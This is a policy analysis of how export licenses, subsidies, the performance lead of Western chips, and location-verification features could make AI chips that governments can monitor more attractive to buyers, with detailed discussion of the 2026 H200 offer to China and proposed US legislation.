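# Policy levers that make governed AI chips more attractive than ungoverned ones

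## Governed and ungoverned chips, and how a buyer chooses between them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most AI chips in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the largest share of them. The US government restricts where companies may ship the fastest AI chips, because a rival's armed forces or intelligence agencies could use an AI system trained on them. Some newer chips have features that let a government or a vendor check whether the buyer is complying with those restrictions. A *governed chip* is an AI chip with a working feature that lets an outside party verify or limit the chip's location, user or use. An *ungoverned chip* has no such feature or has a disabled one.

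Many buyers would rather not have outsiders monitor their hardware, and many of them can find chips that nobody monitors. Governments, vendors and researchers have therefore proposed, and in some cases tried, ways to make governed chips the better purchase, such as faster export approval, subsidies and legal guarantees against abuse. Whether these work depends heavily on the buyer, especially on how much the buyer minds being monitored.

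### Why governments want to know where chips go

Unlike algorithms and data sets, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects. A few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the supply chain for the best ones (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has used that concentration to keep advanced chips out of China and some other countries.

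Many of the chips get there anyway. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to map likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user the license does not allow is called *diversion*. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explains why diversion is easy. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so US police rarely have a chance to intervene. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it, and it can be diverted at any of those sales.

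BIS looks for diversion by reading trade data, taking tips from industry and sending inspectors to customers' sites. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls assume someone can check where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, yet provide no way to do so. Governance features are an attempt to provide one.

Chip governance mechanisms vary a lot in ambition. O'Gara and colleagues describe features that would report a chip's location or how much computing a training run used, and "offline licensing", under which a chip won't run without a current cryptographic permit. Ansari sorts 20 such mechanisms by readiness and lists hardware that counts a chip's operations for regulators among those that still need research. For now, a governed chip mostly means a chip whose location somebody can check. Location checks are a much milder imposition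 than a permit that stops the chip working when it lapses, and conflating the two leads to mistakes about what buyers will tolerate.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The leading method is *ping-based location verification*, which sets an upper limit on a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing signals' round trips. Suppose a batch of chips is licensed for export to a data center near Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server at a known address in the city sends one of the chips a random number. The chip returns a signed reply, and the server records the elapsed time.

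Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km out and back, so the chip is at most 100*t* km away:

distance ≤ 100 km × *t*

A round trip of 1 ms therefore means the chip is within 100 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between the two cities over fiber takes at least 25 ms, however good the connection.

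The reply time sets only a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Routers, congestion, winding cable routes and the chip's own processing all add time, and each extra tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km to the circle's radius. An owner can also add delay on purpose to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot remove the travel time of light to make it look closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply is weak evidence of where it is, so the method needs servers close to where chips are supposed to be. Using several servers narrows down the location, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

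In practice, location verification can only place a chip within a fairly wide area. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An earlier estimate, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranged from about 10 km to about 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city, or a site at the southern tip of Malaysia from one across the strait in Singapore. Even a precise location doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters when the owner rents it out over the internet.

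Satellite positioning is far more precise, but IAPS reports that a cheat can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared the available methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria. A cost simulation also favored pings. CSET is still cautious about this result. It expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, and it thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. One shortcoming, according to IAPS, is that a system that converts delay into distance using ordinary internet speeds will underestimate the distance to a chip on a private fiber line, where signals meet no congestion and arrive sooner.

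Timing alone cannot establish which chip replied, so the server also needs *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity or the software it runs. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. When a server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it, along with a measurement of its own software if the server requests one, and anybody with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. The random number prevents an owner from replaying an old reply. Attestation works only if the key stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to the chip might extract the key, after which an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by physical quirks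 of its hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests.

Nvidia already has a product of this general kind, free software called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation it relies on works only on Nvidia's recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

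### Where a reluctant buyer can go

One alternative to a governed chip is an older one. Chips that Nvidia sold before it supported the feature still work, and many owners can lawfully keep or resell them. A second is a smuggled chip. It may be a recent model with the feature built in, but it is effectively ungoverned if the smuggler has disabled the feature or keeps the chip off the internet. The third is a chip from a supplier that leaves the feature out. These suppliers are mostly Chinese designers such as Huawei, and their output will probably grow, since *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds no sign that American sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, have altered China's drive to build its own chips.

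Buyers with the most to hide are the most likely to choose ungoverned chips, because a location check can put a smuggler out of business but is only a minor burden for an honest data center. A voluntary scheme therefore tends to keep the customers who worried regulators least.

### The export-control terms

Several of the levers work through export rules. A *license* is BIS's permission to ship a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. Some applications are reviewed under a *presumption of denial*, which means BIS refuses them unless the applicant gives a strong enough reason to approve. Others get *case-by-case review*, which has no such default. Either standard can end in approval or refusal, but a buyer's odds are much better under case-by-case review.

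The standard depends on the destination and the chip. BIS generally applies the strictest treatment to the *arms-embargoed group*, which it lists as Country Group D:5. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules also cover companies elsewhere that are headquartered in those countries or others in the group. The main measure of a chip is its *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800. Chips above it fall under control category 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

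These lines can change, as they did in January 2026, when BIS moved chips of about the H200's class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the Trump administration's 25 percent tariff on such sales and warns exporters that wider access does not mean lighter enforcement. The wait for a license matters as well as the review standard. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS, and a buyer with an empty data center will pay something to avoid the delays.

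### The buyer's comparison

A buyer who can get either kind of chip prefers the governed one when

*v*<sub>g</sub> − *p*<sub>g</sub> − *c* + *b* ≥ *v*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub> − *r*

Here *v* is the value of the computing a chip does over its working life and *p* is the chip's price, with subscripts marking the governed and ungoverned chips. The term *c* is the cost the buyer assigns to the monitoring, and *b* is the *inducement*, a benefit the buyer gets only by choosing governed chips. The last term, *r*, is the expected cost of the ungoverned chip beyond its price, from penalties, delay and lost support.

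Inducements change the choice only for buyers with moderate monitoring costs, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a governed chip is worth $50,000 to a buyer and costs $30,000, while an older ungoverned chip is worth $32,000, costs $18,000 and brings $2,000 of expected trouble. The right-hand side is then $12,000 and the left-hand side is $20,000 − *c* + *b*. A buyer who puts the cost of monitoring at $3,000 chooses the governed chip without an inducement. One who puts it at $15,000 needs an inducement of $7,000. A buyer who would lose $100,000 by revealing the chip's location needs $92,000, which is about three times the chip's price and more than any plausible subsidy.

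The levers act on different terms:

| Lever | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Performance lead of Western chips | Raises *v*<sub>g</sub> relative to *v*<sub>u</sub> |
| Faster or likelier export licenses | Raises *b* |
| Larger country or company allocations | Raises *b* |
| Subsidies and public computing time | Raises *b* |
| Government purchasing rules | Raises *b* |
| Drivers, firmware and support for registered chips only | Raises *r* |
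| Security features | Raises *v*<sub>g</sub> |
| Guarantees against remote shutdown and data collection | Lowers *c* |
| Enforcement against smuggling | Raises *r*, and often *p*<sub>u</sub> |

Some of these assignments are arbitrary. Lost vendor support could just as well count as a lower *v*<sub>u</sub>, and a plain discount as a lower *p*<sub>g</sub>, as long as each effect is counted only once.

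The term *c* varies the most from buyer to buyer, and it depends on who receives the data as well as on what the data are. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, stresses that the bill it favors would leave location data with companies, which would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. A foreign bank or ministry might well assign a different *c* to each arrangement, even though the chip does the same thing in both.

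The comparison also leaves out customers who rent time on someone else's chips instead of buying their own. A rented chip passes every location check if it is where its license requires, no matter who rents it.

### Inducement or mandate

A *mandate* is a legal duty to use or sell governed chips, whatever the buyer prefers. The clearest example is the proposed Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would require security mechanisms, possibly including periodic location checks, on chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090 before export. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them, according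 to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defense authorization act.

A *license preference*, meaning faster, likelier or broader export approval for chips or buyers that accept verification, is harder to classify. It is an inducement only if the buyer could lawfully or practically get chips without accepting verification. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company can get a license in two months if it accepts location checks and in eight months if it does not. The preference is then an inducement worth six months of earlier computing. If BIS instead applied a presumption of denial to every application without location checks, the company would still have a choice on paper, but it would have no lawful way to get the American chip ungoverned, so the preference would work as a mandate.

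Whether a rule is an inducement or a mandate depends on whether the buyer has a practical alternative to governed chips. Even under the stricter rule, a company that would consider Huawei or smuggled chips has one, so BIS still needs to make governed chips more attractive to it. A company with American investors and software written for Nvidia hardware may have none, in which case the same rule is a mandate.

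A private seller's conditions can also be hard to refuse, even when no law requires them. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). No statute compels those companies to accept, but they need to do so to get Nvidia's chips, and a neocloud whose customers insist on new Nvidia hardware can hardly refuse.

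Even under a true mandate, buyers could still choose between governed and ungoverned chips. The Chip Security Act would stop American companies from exporting new high-end chips without the required feature, but it would not recall older chips already abroad or apply to Huawei.

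## The performance lead of Western chips as the source of leverage

Buyers who turn down a governed chip usually have to settle for a slower one. That gap gives American suppliers and the US government something to bargain with. Unlike a subsidy, it costs them nothing extra, since Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, would build better chips anyway. The argument that the gap is enough to make buyers accept monitoring has four premises:

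1. Western chips do more work per dollar and per watt than anything else the buyer can get.
2. Western suppliers or their governments act together, so nobody offers the same chip without conditions.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the conditions to bind.
4. The buyer's own government lets the buyer accept them.

If all four hold, buyers will accept any conditions that cost them less than the lead is worth. In the terms of the buyer's comparison, the lead is worth

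*L* = (*v*<sub>g</sub> − *p*<sub>g</sub>) − (*v*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub>)

per chip, and without any inducement a buyer will tolerate a monitoring cost *c* of up to *L* + *r*. In the invented example above, *L* was $6,000 and *r* was $2,000, so the buyer would put up with $8,000 of monitoring.

If a smuggler sells the same chip without conditions, *v*<sub>u</sub> rises to about *v*<sub>g</sub>, and *L* shrinks to the difference in price. If the buyer's government forbids the purchase, *L* has no effect, however large it is. There is good evidence that Western chips are better, but the argument for leverage is weaker on these other two points, and in China's case it fails mostly because Beijing restricts purchases.

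### The size of the lead

The two most important specifications are TPP and memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a trained model. The figures below come from the manufacturers or are calculated from their figures. The two later Huawei chips are planned products from a roadmap the company presented in September 2025.

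| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper generation) | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, planned for late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960, planned for late 2027 | 16,000 | 9,600 |

The B200 has nearly three times the TPP of the 910C, and Nvidia has since moved to a faster generation, Vera Rubin. Under Huawei's own plan, the 960 will reach the H200's TPP more than three years after the H200 went on sale, but the 960's memory bandwidth would exceed the B200's. Chinese chips are therefore likely to be at less of a disadvantage in running models (*inference*) than in training them.

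Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910C chips and performs about 300 million billion 16-bit operations per second on roughly 560 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with 72 Blackwell chips, performs about 180 million billion on roughly 145 kilowatts, so it does about 2.3 times as much computing per watt.

Software adds to the lead because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that moves to Huawei has to adapt and retest its code. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match and is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software.

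Prices in China also suggest that Western chips have a lead. One person familiar with the market told Reuters that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, for a model two generations behind Nvidia's newest. The price does not measure the gap with Huawei directly, because demand for all AI computing has grown, but few buyers would pay so much if they could get enough Huawei chips to do the same job at an ordinary price.

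### When the slower chip is the better buy

A lead in performance is not always a lead in value for money. Suppose a Western chip does 100 units of work, costs $30,000 and draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A Chinese chip does 60 units, costs $17,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts. Both run continuously for four years, or about 35,000 hours. The cost per unit of work is the price plus the electricity bill, divided by the units of work:

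| Situation | Western chip | Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $346 | $371 |
| The same, with a $2,000 subsidy on the Chinese chip | $346 | $338 |
| Electricity at 3 cents, no subsidy | $314 | $310 |

With these invented numbers, a subsidy of only 12 percent of the price reverses the ranking. Cheap electricity also reverses it, but only barely, because electricity costs much less than the chip over four years.

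The example leaves out two things that favor the Western chip. It assumes that the work divides easily among a larger number of slower chips, which is roughly true of answering users' questions but much less true of training one large model. It also assumes that the buyer can get as many Chinese chips as it wants, but supply currently looks like the tighter constraint.

### Whether anyone offers the same chip without conditions

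US export law binds both Nvidia and AMD, so the two companies do not need to agree on conditions. A buyer who dislikes the terms on Nvidia's H200 will face the same terms on AMD's MI325X.

Smugglers are the obvious alternative to sellers of governed chips, and high Chinese prices give them good reason to stay in business. The same server sellers offered machines with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China at all, for more than 20 million yuan each. A smuggled chip at three times the normal price is a poor bargain for most companies, but its availability limits what a seller of governed chips can demand.

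Renting is cheaper and has mostly been legal. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a top Nvidia chip could rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against this with new rules, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes as restrictions on remote access to advanced US chips and servers. The rules also add license requirements for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is too early to know how well they work.

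Nvidia itself is the third weak point. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly $12,000 per card. The orders may not all be delivered, and the cards are no substitute for an H200 in training. For inference, though, a buyer may well prefer many weaker cards to fewer chips that come with inspections and reporting duties. By offering the weaker cards without those conditions, Nvidia reduces its own leverage to impose them on its stronger chips.

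Allied governments matter more to controls on chipmaking equipment than to controls on chips. China's ability to produce its own chips depends on equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the proposed MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of such equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have already softened the servicing rules. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, while the current one would require US permission.

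### How long the lead will last

Sellers can enforce conditions on a chip only while the buyer still wants to buy more of them. Suppose monitoring costs a buyer $3,000 per chip and the performance lead is worth $6,000 per chip today. The buyer will prefer governed chips for another 18 months if the lead's value shrinks by $2,000 a year, or for six years if it shrinks by $500 a year. A company that expects the faster decline has a reason to start moving its software to Huawei now, well before the Chinese chip is the better one.

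Huawei's roadmap suggests that Nvidia will keep its lead in TPP until at least 2028. China's production limits are probably a better reason to expect the lead to last. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that autumn put Huawei's 2026 target at about 600,000 of its 910C chips. Both figures are more than a year old, and the first came from an official with a policy to defend. Even 600,000 is small compared with Nvidia's output of several million data-center chips a year.

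Chinese chip factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. They also struggle to get enough of the stacked high-speed memory that AI chips need. Money cannot quickly fix either shortage, so a subsidy that makes Huawei's chips cheaper does not by itself increase their supply.

Huawei will probably serve Chinese customers first while its chips are scarce. A data center in Malaysia or Brazil may therefore struggle to buy them in bulk, so threatening to switch from Nvidia may give it less bargaining power than the chips' specifications suggest.

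### The H200 offer to China

Buyers in China have had the strongest reasons to want Nvidia's chips, but they have also been the least free to accept the terms. US export controls at first barred the H200 from China. After a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

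The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. The switch to case-by-case review applies to chips for users in China and Macau with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Both ceilings sit just above AMD's MI325X. To qualify, an exporter has to certify that:

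- American customers can get the chip without delay, and production for China takes no factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau stay at or below 50 percent of shipments to US customers;
- the sale breaks none of the rules on military or other prohibited users;
- the Chinese recipient screens its own customers, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely;
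- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests samples from each shipment there before export.

The exporter must also list remote users who are based in, or have parent companies based in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies apply more readily when refusal is not the default.

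TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to pass through the United States for the laboratory tests. This also let the government collect its 25 percent tariff, which is $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Washington was therefore charging for access as well as attaching conditions to it.

None of the conditions on the H200 offer requires a feature inside the chip that reports its location. Hopper-generation chips such as the H200 do not support the attestation that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on. The offer therefore tested whether China would accept American chips on American terms, and only indirectly whether it would accept governed chips.

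### Beijing's response

Chinese companies were willing to buy Nvidia's H200, and by May 2026 Washington had approved sales to 10 of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, however, deliveries were still negligible even as more buyers received licenses (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

The Chinese government was holding them up. That month The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should favor Chinese processors for inference. The US licenses allowed much more. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so ten companies could have bought a million.

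The first chips arrived in August, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. Beijing required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. The US, however, still applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies' data centers in third countries, so Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, was almost the only place that satisfied both governments. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that Hong Kong cannot power the chips.

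Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. By the figures above, the stored chips have more computing power than a year of Huawei's planned 910C production. The 600,000 estimate may be too high, because Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, which would pay for only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia may instead have booked most of the stockpile in other quarters, or not yet booked it.

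Even a much smaller stockpile would show that the companies and the government compare the chips differently. A company that could resell an H200 for three times last year's price plainly values it at more than it costs, including the tariff and paperwork. Beijing was concerned about dependence on US technology, which is a risk to the country but barely affects any one company's finances. It also had security worries and had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. A faster license or a discount for Alibaba would not address either concern.

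Few governments other than China's have a domestic AI chip industry to protect. A Malaysian ministry may dislike American monitoring, but it has much less reason than China's government does to stop a local cloud company from accepting it.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

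Beijing's restrictions are the most likely main reason Nvidia stopped sending chips. They had held back deliveries from the start, and Nvidia had little reason to send more while hundreds of thousands of chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia still had Washington's approval when it stopped, which makes a simple US refusal a less likely explanation.

The timing also suggests American pressure. Huang had resigned the week before. The Commerce Department had issued its remote-access rules one day earlier, and Congress was considering a tougher law. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia created a board committee on national security policy and export controls on the day of the announcement. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan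 Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but that remark would fit either explanation. The cause remains an inference until Nvidia says more, though Beijing had already kept most of the chips out before Nvidia decided.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon remove some chips from the offer by law. Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports will not reduce US supply, break end-user rules or give unauthorized parties remote access, according to Banks's summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill would also prohibit blanket approvals and give Congress 30 days to block a license, Faisal reports.

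Senators added the bill to their version of the annual defense authorization act in July 2026. Beijing promptly denounced it and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The sponsors needed no further approvals, and congressional leaders expected to release the defense package within days. Congress had not passed it as of December 4.

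A ban would undercut the inducement, because the US government can reward a Chinese buyer for accepting location checks only if the buyer gets a chip in return. Banks's summary lists no exception for buyers who accept the checks, so *b* would be zero for Blackwell-class chips in China, and the US government would have only enforcement left. The 30-day window would also weaken the H200 offer, because Congress might block the license. A buyer who values a license at $10,000 per chip should value the offer at about $6,700 if Congress has a one-in-three chance of blocking it.

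The ban may be worth the loss of leverage over Chinese buyers. Its supporters want to keep computing power from Chinese laboratories and the military, and even a well-monitored Blackwell chip in Shenzhen would train Chinese models. The ban also leaves leverage over buyers in most other countries intact.

### Whether conditions speed up Chinese substitution

Critics of export controls say that every restriction helps Huawei, because a Chinese company that cannot count on Nvidia will buy domestic chips, and its money and its engineers' bug reports will make the next generation better. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. The former congressman Todd Tiahrt similarly argues that the defense bill's measures would harm the American chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The best evidence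 for the critics' view is that the switch to domestic chips is well under way in China. James thinks the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market.

Defenders of the controls reply that China decided long ago to replace American chips and will do so whatever Washington offers. Their best evidence is the H200 episode. If US restrictions were the main cause of substitution, relaxing them in January 2026 should have slowed it, but Beijing responded by rationing imports. Tang and Tran also find that H200 sales did not change China's drive for its own chips. And "cornered" is hard to reconcile with the tripled price of H200 servers or with orders for 3 million weaker Nvidia cards.

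However, the H200 evidence is weaker than it looks. Beijing may have rationed the chips in 2026 because the 2022 controls showed that Washington could cut off supply. If so, the restrictions did speed up substitution, and lifting them a few years later could not remove Beijing's reason to avoid relying on US chips.

Huawei already seems to sell nearly every chip it can make. If so, pushing more customers toward it will raise its prices and profits but add little to its output for several years. Over a decade, however, guaranteed customers could pay for factories and equipment that China would not otherwise have, which makes the critics' argument much stronger.

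Almost all of this evidence concerns bans and the threat of bans, which burden buyers far more than a location check does. A buyer who can get as many Blackwell chips as it wants, provided the chips respond to location checks, has much less reason to finance a rival chipmaker than a buyer who cannot get them at all. Monitoring could still drive some buyers away if they suspect that the same feature might one day be used to switch off their chips.

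## Faster export licenses for chips whose location can be verified

BIS can reward buyers who accept monitoring without paying them anything, because many of them need its permission to get Nvidia's best chips. A license preference can take four forms:

- a *shorter review*, in which BIS handles applications with location verification ahead of others;
- a *presumption of approval*, under which BIS grants the license unless it finds a strong reason to refuse;
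- a *license exception*, which lets an exporter ship without applying, as long as the shipment meets published conditions;
- *advance approval of the buyer*, in which BIS examines a company once and exporters can then ship to it repeatedly. BIS calls such a company a *validated end user*.

A shorter review saves time but doesn't make approval more likely. A presumption of approval improves the odds, but BIS staff still have to read the application. License exceptions and advance approval eliminate individual applications, which matters most to a company that buys chips in many batches. They also reduce BIS's control the most, because officials no longer review each shipment before it leaves.

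BIS can adjust these terms for a single class of chip and a single destination, as it did with the H200 offer to China.

### Advance approval for data centers

In October 2024 BIS opened validated end user status to data centers. The program covered countries where the most advanced AI chips needed a license, apart from the arms-embargoed group. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the procedure:

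1. The buyer's own government assures the Commerce and State Departments that the technology will be safe and secure.
2. The company applies. It lists its current and potential customers and any dealings with organizations on US blacklists, describes its physical security and cybersecurity, and explains how much computing each use requires.
3. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviews the application and the company's record on export rules. The company has to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.
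4. If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter listing the items the company may receive and the conditions. A condition might bar staff of blacklisted organizations from the site, or cap the computing power that the company provides to countries of concern.
5. Before the first shipment, the exporter obtains the company's written certification that it will comply. The company then reports to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, how it is using them and who its customers are.

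In return, exporters can send chips to the company, along with nearly everything else a data center needs, without a license for each shipment. The approval does not cover military items. The company may move equipment between its own approved sites but may not pass it to anyone else in the country.

A company that expands every few months gains a lot from this, since it waits once instead of six or eight times. But the program requires much more information than a location check does. A ping shows roughly where a chip is, while the six-monthly reports show who is using it and for what. A cloud company may well care more about keeping its customer list private than its location, and some customers might leave if they knew their names were reported to the US government. In the buyer's comparison, *b* and *c* are therefore both large.

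The program rewarded trustworthy buyers regardless of their hardware. The example conditions in the 2024 notice do not include a location check by the chip itself, so a data center full of ungoverned chips could qualify.

### Certifying chips instead of buyers

BIS could instead vet chip models and give any eligible buyer of an approved model easier access. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, develops this idea in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, part of rebuilding.tech's Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook.

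Burga's plan starts from a license exception for small orders, which let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. He would lower the limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, in countries with a higher risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. A company there could still import up to the original limit if BIS had certified the chips as "High Security".

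To get the certificate, the exporter would have to show that the chip resists tampering, or at least reveals it, and that it has at least one of two features:

- a way for the exporter and BIS to confirm regularly, for example every month, that the chip has not moved to a prohibited country;
- a way to make the chip much less useful for prohibited work, for example by slowing it down once its operating license has been revoked.

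BIS would start accepting applications based on location checks after 60 days and applications based on throttling after 10 months, because throttling needs more research. One certificate would cover every identical chip. The exporter would have to report any successful tampering, and BIS could withdraw the certificate. BIS would set the security goals, and the chip companies would choose the methods and prove that they work, which suits an agency with few engineers.

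Certification would help only mid-sized buyers. A university that wants 100 chips is under the lower limit anyway, and a neocloud that wants 10,000 exceeds both limits and needs a license either way. Certification would let buyers in between purchase, without a license, up to 1,500 more chips a year, worth $37.5 million at Burga's implied price of $25,000 each.

The lower limit would probably reduce smuggling less than Burga expects. He points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Buying 1,700 uncertified chips would take nine shell companies instead of one, which might add $30,000 to a $42.5 million purchase. That expense would not deter a smuggler, though nine companies would leave more of a trail than one.

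Burga also argues that the plan carries little risk because it only tightens the rules for uncertified chips. If someone defeats a certified chip's protections, exports are still no looser than before. This was a good argument when he made it, but the exception he wanted to amend came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025. BIS never enforced it, and in November 2026 withdrew most of it, including several license exceptions. Anyone reviving the plan would probably have to create a new exception, which would loosen the current rules for certified chips. A failure of the protections could then allow exports that BIS would otherwise have stopped.

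Burga cites BIS's treatment of encrypted data as a precedent. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard, and the large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. This shows that BIS can write such a rule and that companies will respond to it. It is weaker evidence that buyers will accept location checks, because most customers already want encryption to keep outsiders away from their data, while a location check gives an outsider information the customer would otherwise have kept private.

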